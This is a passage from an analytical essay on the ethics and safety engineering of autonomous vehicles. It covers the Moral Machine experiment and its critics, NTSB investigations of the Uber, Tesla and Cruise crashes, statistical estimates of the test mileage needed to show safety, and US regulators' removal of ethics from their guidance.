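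That argument depends on what people said they would buy just after imagining a car that kills them. The choice looks different when the size of the risks is considered. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver's yearly risk of death is 100 in a million in an ordinary car and 10 in a million in an autonomous one. If the autonomous car's willingness to sacrifice its passengers added 1% to the remaining risk, the total would be 10.1 in a million. The car would still be far safer for the driver than an ordinary one, so a buyer who cared only about survival would choose it. Bonnefon and colleagues recognised that such crashes may be extremely rare, but expected people to give them disproportionate weight in their decisions because of their emotional impact. They also warned that attitudes to such a new issue might not last.

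### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, the same three researchers and their collaborators launched the Moral Machine, an online game in ten languages. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Each dilemma consists of two pictures of a crash, and the player clicks on the outcome they prefer. In one example, the car's brakes have suddenly failed. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. A functional safety engineer would rate the brake failure ASIL D and concentrate on preventing it, but in the game it has already happened.

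A session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the software draws the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities, with two dilemmas on each of six factors: species, number of victims, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. In every dilemma, the software also randomly varies whether the car has to swerve to save a given group, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each group has one to five members from a cast of 20 characters, including a baby, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

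Because the factors vary independently, Awad and colleagues could use conjoint analysis to estimate the effect of each one separately. For age, they subtracted the probability that players spared the older characters from the probability that they spared the younger ones, averaging over the other factors. The difference was 0.49. Since exactly one group survives, players must have saved the younger group about 75% of the time.

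Players' three strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured women, the fit, people of high status and people crossing legally. They had only weak preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. They spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often, and they spared the criminal less often than the dog.

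Nearly half a million players also answered questions about themselves. Men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious players all leaned the same way on every factor, though not equally strongly. Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

- The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe.
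- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its players had a much weaker preference for saving the young.
- The Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Its players had stronger preferences for saving the young, women and the fit, and a weaker one for saving humans over pets.

Players in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly. Players in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally. A manufacturer that followed local opinion would therefore give a jaywalker less protection in some countries than in others.

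### What the averages hide

Awad and colleagues acknowledged that their players had chosen to take part and might not represent their countries. They thought the players probably resembled the internet-connected people who would adopt the cars first. But a car can also hit people who would never buy one, and their views matter at least as much.

The game also assumed that the car could identify children and elderly people, and predict who would die, with certainty. Awad and colleagues called these assumptions technologically unrealistic but needed them to keep the project manageable.

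A more serious problem is that players could not say that a factor should not count. An average of 0.49 for age could mean that nearly everyone leans towards saving the young, or that 49% of players always save the young while the other 51% ignore age and their choices split evenly. In the second case, most players would want cars to ignore age, even though the published result is a strong preference for youth.

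### Adding an option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether forcing people to choose between groups changed their answers. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each population. Half had to say which group a car should kill, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine results. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

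In another survey, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered who those people were. Bigman and Gray compared the Moral Machine to an imaginary game that made people choose between Black and white victims. Players' choices might show a racial bias, but this would not mean that people wanted racist cars on the road.

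In a reply published alongside the paper, the Moral Machine team pointed out that the first two options in Bigman and Gray's survey contained the word "kill", while the third referred only to treating lives equally. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had run a second survey in which the third option also mentioned killing, and support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions.

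The team also released unpublished data from the game. After the 13 dilemmas, players could set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning that the factor should make no difference. Among the 585,531 players who moved at least one slider, equal treatment was the most common choice for gender, fitness and status, but not for age. Yet in the dilemmas, players had favoured high-status characters. The slider data are better evidence than the dilemmas alone, although each slider started at an estimate based on the player's earlier answers, which may have influenced the final setting.

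The two sides therefore agreed more than their exchange suggests, and disagreed mainly about age. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) returned to that dispute in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. An option to treat people equally does not specify what a car should do, so they replaced it with three specific rules that ignore personal features: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two types of victim. When each rule was available, the 102 participants chose staying on course 76% of the time, random choice 67% and alternation 61%.

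Support for ignoring gender was high however the researchers asked, while support for ignoring age was not:

| Third option | Ignore gender | Ignore age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray, first survey) | 98% | 77% |
| Decide whom to kill without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second survey) | 93% | 61% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 90% | 41% |

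Although the last sample was small and the surveys differed in other ways, the table suggests that many people support treating young and old equally in principle but hesitate when they see that it could mean running over a child. Germany's ethics commission had already ruled out distinctions by age in 2017.

Other work suggests that people care whether the car selects its victims deliberately. According to Paulo and colleagues, De Freitas and Cikara found in 2021 that people were more outraged by cars programmed to kill a particular group than by cars that chose at random, even when the programming spared the group they favoured. Paulo and colleagues think people like random choice mainly because it is impartial. In their own survey, staying on course was more popular, which supports this explanation.

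### Uncertain crashes

Participants also tended to favor staying on course when researchers did not assume that the car knows what will happen. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, ran two experiments with 1,638 people. A car had to stay in its lane or swerve, and it might hit someone either way. Only some participants learned the probabilities.

The participants' judgements varied more with the probabilities when they knew them. Overall, they considered staying in the lane and braking hard a reasonable default, even where swerving would have reduced the expected harm, which conflicts with Goodall's formula. A car's probability estimates can be wrong, so people have a reason to want a large reduction in expected harm before it swerves towards somebody who was not in danger, even if a utilitarian could call this a bias against action.

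Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, used the physics of tyres to argue for a similar rule: given how little the car would know, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. The earlier comparison of stopping and swerving distances suggests that this is not always true on motorways. Still, an engineering argument and a survey of the public had produced nearly the same default, which needs no information about the victims.

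### Preferences as a basis for policy

Even a perfect survey would not settle whether lawmakers should act on it. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) objected in a letter to *Nature* titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. The philosopher John Harris was harsher in *The Immoral Machine* (2019), accusing the experimenters of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about what the cars can do and about the nature of morality and law. According to Cecchini and colleagues, one of his criticisms is that the experiment wrongly treats personal preferences as moral judgements. For example, a player can choose that a homeless man should die without giving a reason.

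Awad and colleagues wrote that public preferences should not necessarily decide policy, and that their own data did not settle what those preferences were. They argued for collecting them on practical grounds, because people might refuse to use the cars if ethicists agreed on a rule that the public hated. They also argued that a government that gives children no special protection should be ready to explain why, because there will be a backlash when a car kills a child to save an adult. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, they added that nobody could observe real purchases before the cars went on sale, so researchers had to ask about hypothetical ones.

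This answers part of the objection, because a forecast of public anger is relevant to policy even though it does not show that the anger is justified. But the forecast is reliable only to the extent that the game resembles real crashes. The public may react differently to a car that misidentified somebody than to one that identified everyone correctly and selected a victim.

Awad and colleagues also wrote that these decisions "cannot be left solely to either the engineers or the ethicists". They wanted the public to take part, but players of their game could only choose between victims, not give their views on the risks that engineers were already distributing when they set braking thresholds and following distances.

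### Ordinary driving

Cecchini and colleagues at North Carolina State University proposed avoiding fatal dilemmas altogether and using virtual reality to show people everyday traffic decisions instead. They argued that the Moral Machine feels like a video game, so players may not take the deaths seriously. They also objected that it leaves out the character and intentions of the people involved, which strongly affect everyday moral judgements. *Ditching the Trolley Problem* (Shipman, 2023), the university's account of the project, describes seven such traffic scenarios.

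The group then tested two written scenarios in *Morality on the road* (2025), a survey of 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one, a parent driving a child to school approaches a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops or speeds up. The child then either arrives on time or misses school after a minor crash. The parent's character, the choice at the light and the outcome each affected how acceptable respondents found the driver's conduct. The study detected no difference in how respondents who leaned towards utilitarianism, duty-based ethics or virtue ethics weighed these factors.

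Developers do have to decide what a car should do at a yellow light. However, the study asked about human drivers, and a car does not have a caring or abusive character. The study also told participants how the journey ended, and they judged the driver more favourably if nothing went wrong. A developer has to set the rule before knowing the outcome, and needs to know what chance of a crash people would accept to save time.

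### What a safety engineer could have used

None of these surveys could have supplied exposure ratings. Under ISO 26262, every Moral Machine dilemma has the highest severity class, because somebody dies, and the highest controllability class, because nobody can escape, but no exposure class. Awad and colleagues thought the frequency of dilemmas was extremely hard to estimate, partly because drivers who die cannot report having faced one. They argued that society should agree on what to do however rare the cases are. That may be right for a moral rule, but an engineer dividing a testing budget between dilemmas and faulty brakes needs to know how often each occurs.

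The surveys were more useful as evidence of which distributions of risk the public rejects. Large majorities did not want cars to sort people by gender or status, so engineers had no reason to build software that recognises either for this purpose. The public did care about the number of victims, whereas ISO's severity scale does not count deaths. Bigman and Gray's first survey asked eight questions, and equal treatment was the most popular answer to all except the one about the number of victims.

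The results on passengers and pedestrians could have informed a standard. When Moral Machine players set the sliders, they most often chose to give both groups equal weight, but the buyers in the earlier surveys preferred cars that protected their passengers. A manufacturer competing for those buyers has an incentive to favour passengers, and a common rule would remove it. For example, a standards committee could require planning software to give equal weight to injuries inside and outside the car. Assessors could check this by running thousands of simulated crashes, which would reveal a bias that might not be visible in a single real crash.

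## Crash investigations and driving records

Philosophers and survey designers used hypothetical crashes, but from 2016 investigators had real ones to study. The most detailed accounts come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates the causes of accidents and does not assign legal blame. Its reports help establish whether a fatal crash involved a malfunction, the kind of hazard ISO 26262 addresses, or a forced choice between victims, as in a trolley case.

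### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed her. A human operator was in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

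| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes she is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | It switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown", and predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | It classifies her as a bicycle, with the same two predictions |
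| 1.5 | 44 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and can no longer steer around her. A one-second delay in braking begins |
| 0.2 | 41 | The delay ends. The car sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator starts to steer |

The car detected Herzberg from more than 100 metres away, but its software never identified that she was crossing the road. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in the left lane would continue in that lane. Each time Herzberg's classification changed, the software discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary.

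The designers had also not included crossing a road away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

When the software finally recognised an emergency, Uber's design prevented it from braking hard. Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² each second. The software then waited one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the danger or the operator took over. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently,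 even if braking hard would make the crash less severe.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. By the same calculation, braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But within Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would have fallen only to between 30 and 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised that limit fourfold and let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision.

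The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could brake for pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes were not designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it may have been too favourable. However, in a British research centre's test on a closed course, the system also avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

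The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

Uber's test division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It filmed the operators but rarely reviewed the footage, even though its occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

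### Neither a dilemma nor a broken part

Investigators found no mechanical defects, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failures. An engineer could argue that the changing classifications were unintended behaviour and therefore a malfunction under ISO 26262. But the designers intended the delay and the lack of hard braking, so these fall outside the standard's definition of a hazard and within the scope of SOTIF.

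The crash did not involve a dilemma either. The car only had to slow down to spare Herzberg, and the NTSB describes nobody else whom this would have endangered. None of the algorithms that philosophers had proposed for choosing between victims would have helped, because the software did not recognise that there was a pedestrian in front of the car.

The crash did involve a moral choice. By adding the braking delay, Uber had accepted more danger to people in front of the car in order to reduce false alarms, which can cause rear-end crashes. Uber had some reason to worry about these crashes. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The report does not give the number of rear-end crashes that followed unnecessary braking.

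The decision about the delay is evidence against a clean division of labour between engineers and ethicists. It was a technical decision that also involved a moral judgement, and neither a malfunction analysis nor a theory of whom a car should hit would have examined it. However, the crash does not show that safety engineers lacked the right methods. An STPA analyst asks when a command could come too late, and an ordinary safety management system, which Uber had not put in place, would have included checks on the operators.

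### The operator as a moral crumple zone

Two years before the crash, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had written about "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had only limited control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

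The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years' probation.

The concept does not fit perfectly, because the operator had more control than the people Elish had in mind. She could see the road, had working brakes and was breaking a rule she knew. But her job was to watch an automated system for failures, and the investigators cited decades of research showing that people do this poorly and get worse at it as the system becomes more reliable. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had nevertheless made her its main defence in an emergency, removed the colleague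 who might have kept her alert and seldom checked what she was doing. Holding her responsible for watching television is consistent with holding Uber responsible for depending so heavily on her.

Optimistic ratings on the ISO 26262 controllability scale can similarly shift both the work of preventing a crash and the blame for it onto the driver. Engineers who assume an attentive driver can give a hazard a lower rating, and if the driver then fails to react, investigators can point to an obvious human error.

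### Williston

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The car drove under the trailer without braking, and the impact sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver. The two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

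Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a warning seven times, and each time the system let the driver carry on after he briefly touched the wheel. Tesla's manual said that automatic steering was only for roads with entry and exit ramps, but the driver could switch it on elsewhere, including on the road where he died.

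NHTSA found no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the automatic brakes. Tesla had designed the brakes for rear-end collisions, and none of the carmakers that NHTSA surveyed had designed theirs to respond to crossing traffic. The NTSB accepted that the system had not been designed to recognise the lorry. It blamed the crash on the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation, but found that the system's design had contributed to that overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for so long.

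The two agencies' findings are compatible because the agencies were answering different questions. A car can perform as designed even when its design encourages dangerous use. Salay and colleagues had criticised ISO 26262 for leaving out this kind of danger. Again, the car did not have to choose between victims, since braking for the lorry would have been the right response for everyone involved.

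### The pedestrian under the Cruise taxi

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who had stopped in a crosswalk, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked hard but ran her over. It stopped, then started driving again with her underneath.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed the company's response, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, analysed the crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

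| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal. The taxi is travelling at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane. The taxi has accelerated to about 13.5 mph because it predicts she will be out of its way |
| −4.8 | The taxi's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but it does not consider that possibility |
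| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane. Immediate braking would avoid her completely |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about six metres |

Cruise had programmed the taxi to pull over after some collisions to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level. Pulling over makes sense after a car scrapes another vehicle, because it clears the road. Here the taxi had lost track of the woman and misclassified the impact, so this safety function made her injuries worse. The taxi could have dragged her for up to 30 metres, but the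 software stopped it when her legs made a wheel slip.

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, but acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving. Koopman suggested that the taxi should have waited for their approval, and speculated that Cruise had designed it to move quickly because earlier taxis had drawn criticism for blocking traffic. If so, the designers had weighed a small benefit to many road users against a rare but severe harm to one person.

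Trolley cases and the Moral Machine could not have revealed this problem, because they end at the moment of impact and assume that the car has located everyone. People would easily agree that, after a crash, a car should not move until it has located the injured person. It is harder to build a car that can detect when it lacks this information.

Cruise then damaged itself by how it handled the news. In a filing with a California regulator, Cruise (2024) released Quinn Emanuel's findings. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Executives decided to let a video "speak for itself" instead of mentioning the dragging, but connection problems probably kept some of the officials from seeing it properly. Journalists saw only a shorter video that left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had deliberately misled regulators,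 but the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. California suspended the company's driverless permit, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

Cruise's executives had concentrated on proving that the Nissan's driver was at fault. The driver was at fault for the first impact, but that did not explain why the taxi moved again. RSS, Mobileye's set of rules, also relies heavily on fault, but a car that is not responsible for a collision still has to avoid making it worse.

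### How many miles it takes to prove a car safe

Three crashes can reveal design faults but cannot show whether autonomous vehicles are safer overall than human drivers. That comparison requires many miles of driving, because fatal crashes are rare. Goodall reported a calculation by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith that, in the United States in 2009, one vehicle was involved in a fatal crash for every 65 million miles driven. Vehicles covered 2,954 billion miles that year, and 45,435 were involved in fatal crashes.

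Suppose that an autonomous vehicle is exactly as dangerous as this average and that its fatal crashes occur at random. Its chance of driving *n* million miles without one is

P = e^(−n/65)

To be 99% confident that the car is safer than average, this chance must be at most 1%, because otherwise a clean record could too easily be luck. Setting P to 0.01 gives n = 65 × ln 100 = 65 × 4.6, or about 300 million miles. The same method gives 725,000 miles for crashes of all kinds, which are about 400 times more common.

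By April 2013, Google's cars had driven just over 435,000 miles with one crash, which the company said had happened under human control. This record was not enough for either test, and human drivers had also intervened to prevent accidents.

The 300 million miles apply only if there are no fatal crashes. Each one that occurs raises the distance needed:

| Fatal crashes | Miles needed for 99% confidence |
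|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 430 million |
| 2 | 550 million |
| 5 | 850 million |

Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at the RAND Corporation, published a better-known version of the calculation in *Driving to Safety*. They counted deaths, not vehicles in fatal crashes, and used a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. Goodall's figure of 300 million miles is higher only because it uses 99% confidence. At that level, Kalra and Paddock's death rate would require about 420 million miles.

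Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving at 25 mph, day and night, would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before selling the cars and would need other methods as well. Safety engineers had reached the same conclusion through other reasoning, which is partly why they turned to safety cases.

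### What the fleets' records show

Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. That distance is too short to give much evidence about the risk of deaths, because a fleet with a fatal crash rate equal to Goodall's average would have about a 93% chance of covering it without a fatal crash.

Waymo has driven much further, and in February 2026 it put its total at nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared crash rates over the first 56.7 million of these miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Serious-injury crashes are uncommon, so the 85% figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval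 39% to 99%).

This is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on similar roads, but it does not apply to other companies' cars or to places where Waymo does not drive. The researchers worked for Waymo, and they had to adjust the human crash figures because people do not report every crash.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo taxi, and killed a person in another vehicle. The crash closely resembled Goodall's example of a car hit from behind while stopped at a red light. The taxi was not to blame, but the 2009 statistics count every vehicle involved in a fatal crash, regardless of fault. By that measure, Waymo would need to drive at least 430 million miles to pass Goodall's test.

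Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a fair human baseline is hard to find, and that being "better than human driver" on average is not enough if the cars break traffic laws or transfer risk from one group to another. For example, San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents involving driverless taxis, such as cars blocking firefighters, and 11 of them were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. The district has an unusually high number of emergency calls, which probably explains much of the concentration, but its residents bear the risk of a delayed fire engine whether or not they ever use the taxis. Koopman, a safety engineer, and Widen, a law professor, used incident reports to raise a worry similar to one that ethicists had raised about cyclists ten years earlier.

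### How often a real dilemma arises

No one seems to have published an estimate, from crash databases or from recordings of ordinary driving, of how often a vehicle has to choose between harming different people. The evidence is thin partly because crash investigators record what a vehicle hit, but seldom what else it could have hit. To identify a dilemma, a researcher would have to show that the vehicle could no longer avoid a collision, that it could still follow at least two paths, and that different people would have been hurt on each.

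None of the three crashes described above meets these conditions. In each case, earlier braking could have prevented or greatly reduced the harm without sacrificing anyone else. Koopman and Widen list many other incidents but describe none of them as a choice between victims. One taxi hit the back of an articulated bus because it was tracking only the front half, another got stuck in wet concrete, and groups of taxis stopped and blocked streets after losing their connection. Koopman and Widen chose these examples to show gaps in the definition of safety, so the list is not a random sample.

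Uber's 37 earlier crashes and incidents are closer to a complete record for one fleet. Besides the 25 rear-end crashes, other vehicles sideswiped the test cars eight times, pedestrians vandalised them twice and one test car hit a bent post. In the last case, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the human operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. This resembles the bus on the bridge, except that the operator had a much better alternative than driving off the edge. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone was in the parked car, so the choice was probably between a head-on crash and property damage.

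A long driving record without a dilemma would not prove that dilemmas are negligible, which matters to those who argue that even rare ones deserve attention. If someone checked 200 million miles of Waymo's driving and found none, they could be 99% confident, by the calculation that Goodall reported, that dilemmas occur less than once in 43 million miles. At that rate, vehicles across the United States could still face up to 68,000 a year. The true number could also be close to zero, and nobody can tell until researchers record the options a car had as well as the one it took.

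## Evidence that the communities were separate, and why

A few researchers have studied the separation directly by comparing what ethicists and car companies publish, interviewing people who build the cars and, for a related pair of fields, mapping who writes papers with whom. The US government also left a useful record, because it briefly asked manufacturers about ethics and then stopped.

### What ethicists and companies wrote about

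Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, compared academic articles on the ethics of autonomous vehicles with documents that companies had published. They searched two databases for combinations of terms such as "driverless" and "ethics", and kept 238 articles after removing duplicates and irrelevant results. For the company documents, they started with the 66 companies that held a permit to test autonomous vehicles in California in June 2020. They found 86 business and technical reports from 29 of these companies, including Waymo, Tesla, Ford and Toyota, and checked the reports for 21 ethical issues taken from AI guidelines.

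More than half of the articles mentioned the trolley problem, while none of the company reports described such a case. An article attacking the trolley problem also counts as a mention, so the first figure overstates how much ethicists liked it, but it does show that they were arguing about it.

Both groups prioritized safety but meant different things by it. The academics mostly discussed how to program a car for extreme situations. The companies wrote about sensors, testing, protecting people in a crash and winning customers' trust. The companies accepted that crashes would happen. Toyota, for example, wrote that no automated system was likely to prevent them entirely. Several companies treated "edge cases", rare and difficult situations such as a sudden accident ahead, as something to simulate and test.

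The same event can be both a trolley case and an edge case, such as a child running out from behind a parked car. An ethicist might ask whom the car should hit if it can no longer stop, whereas Intel and General Motors asked how fast it should have been going. Both companies wrote that a car should adjust its driving when something blocks its view.

Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles that carry no people, came closest to describing a dilemma. It wrote that in an unavoidable collision its vehicle could put the safety of humans ahead of the vehicle's contents. That is not much of a dilemma, since the contents are goods such as groceries and dry cleaning. Martinho and colleagues suspected that Nuro could be more open than other companies because its vehicles carried no passengers.

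None of the 29 companies addressed fairness, discrimination or justice. This gap is more serious than the absence of trolley cases, because ordinary driving decisions also distribute risk among road users.

The comparison has limits, some of which Martinho and colleagues point out. Companies write such reports for investors, customers and regulators, and the tone was overwhelmingly positive. The sample left out blog posts and web pages, and included nothing from 37 of the 66 companies. Engineers may have discussed dilemmas at length in private. The researchers searched for articles on ethics, so they compared companies with ethicists rather than ethicists with the safety engineers who wrote for conferences and standards committees. The study is good evidence that companies and ethicists talked about different things in public, but weaker evidence about what the engineers thought.

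### Ethics in US guidance

In September 2016, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, published its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, which listed 15 areas, including functional safety and ethics, for manufacturers to address before they tested or sold autonomous vehicles. NHTSA planned to ask each company for a voluntary letter in which an official would sign a statement for each area that the vehicle met the guidance, did not meet it or was not covered by it.

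"System Safety" was third on NHTSA's list. Under it, NHTSA asked companies to follow industry standards, including the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and to carry out a hazard analysis. "Ethical Considerations" was eleventh. NHTSA did not connect the two items, and mentioned neither ethics under the first nor hazard analysis under the second.

The ethics item didn't mention the trolley problem either. It started from three aims that most drivers have: safety, mobility and obeying the law. These aims are usually compatible, but they can conflict when a double-parked car blocks the lane, as in Lin's example of the branch and the double yellow line. Safety can also conflict with itself when a car can protect one person only by endangering another.

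NHTSA's most important point was that a car can follow a moral rule that nobody meant to write. Even without any explicit ethical preference, the car's programming "may establish an implicit or inherent decision rule with significant ethical consequences". For example, a car programmed to stay in the exact centre of its lane will pass cyclists more closely than a driver who moves over. The program therefore favours oncoming traffic over cyclists, even though its developer had not thought about them. Uber's one-second braking delay was also a rule of this kind.

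NHTSA asked manufacturers to make such decisions "consciously and intentionally" and to develop the algorithms openly, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. This was close to Goodall's view of ethics as the distribution of risk. It also gave engineers a task they could have started immediately, looking for implicit rules in their own software.

In September 2017, under a new administration, NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* replaced the 2016 policy. It had 12 elements, with system safety now first. NHTSA said in a paperwork filing that it had removed three elements: ethical considerations, privacy, and registration and certification.

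Officials gave more than one reason for removing ethics from the guidance. *Overview of New Voluntary Guidance* (Williams, 2017), a presentation by an NHTSA programme manager, said that the new version "deletes premature and burdensome items", without naming them. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Secretary Chao Revamps Federal Policies for Automated Vehicles (Pt. 1)* (2017) reported that ethics and privacy were particularly controversial, and that NHTSA removed them because its expectations were unclear. An official told reporters that more research was needed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *First Take* quotes NHTSA's website as saying that the removed topics "remain important and are areas for further discussion and research". NHTSA had decided to concentrate on topics that were closer to being ready for use. In an endnote to the new guidance, it still called ethics important for companies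 to deliberate.

If the ethics item was unclear, NHTSA could have rewritten it, perhaps by asking each company to list the implicit rules it had found, but waiting made more sense if the item was premature. NHTSA described the 12 remaining elements as the consensus across the industry, which had no consensus on ethics.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the change for that reason, writing in *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance* that there was no consensus on an appropriate ethical framework. This is a fair objection to imposing one framework on everyone, but it is less convincing against the 2016 text, which asked companies to make their choices deliberately and openly without telling them which to make. The president of the main carmakers' association appeared at the launch of the new guidance and praised its safety, flexibility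 and clarity.

Critics concentrated on other losses. EPIC's *NHTSA Revised Automated Vehicle Policy Lacks Privacy Safeguards, Senate Considers Draft Bill* (2017) objected to the lack of mandatory standards and privacy protection. The Future of Privacy Forum listed ethics among the removed items but discussed only privacy. Unlike the ethics of driving, privacy had organisations to advocate for it and another federal agency already responsible for it.

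The removal probably changed little in practice, since no manufacturer had sent in a letter on any of the 15 areas, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. But it did affect what companies wrote afterwards. NHTSA now encouraged them to publish safety self-assessments covering the 12 elements, and several of the reports that Martinho and colleagues read were such self-assessments, including those from General Motors, Nuro and Mercedes-Benz. The companies' silence about moral choices therefore came partly from following an outline from which the government had removed the subject. The new guidance kept the example of crossing a double line, under the heading of traffic laws, but dropped the conflict between the safety of a car's occupants and that of other people.

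### Interviews with people who build the cars

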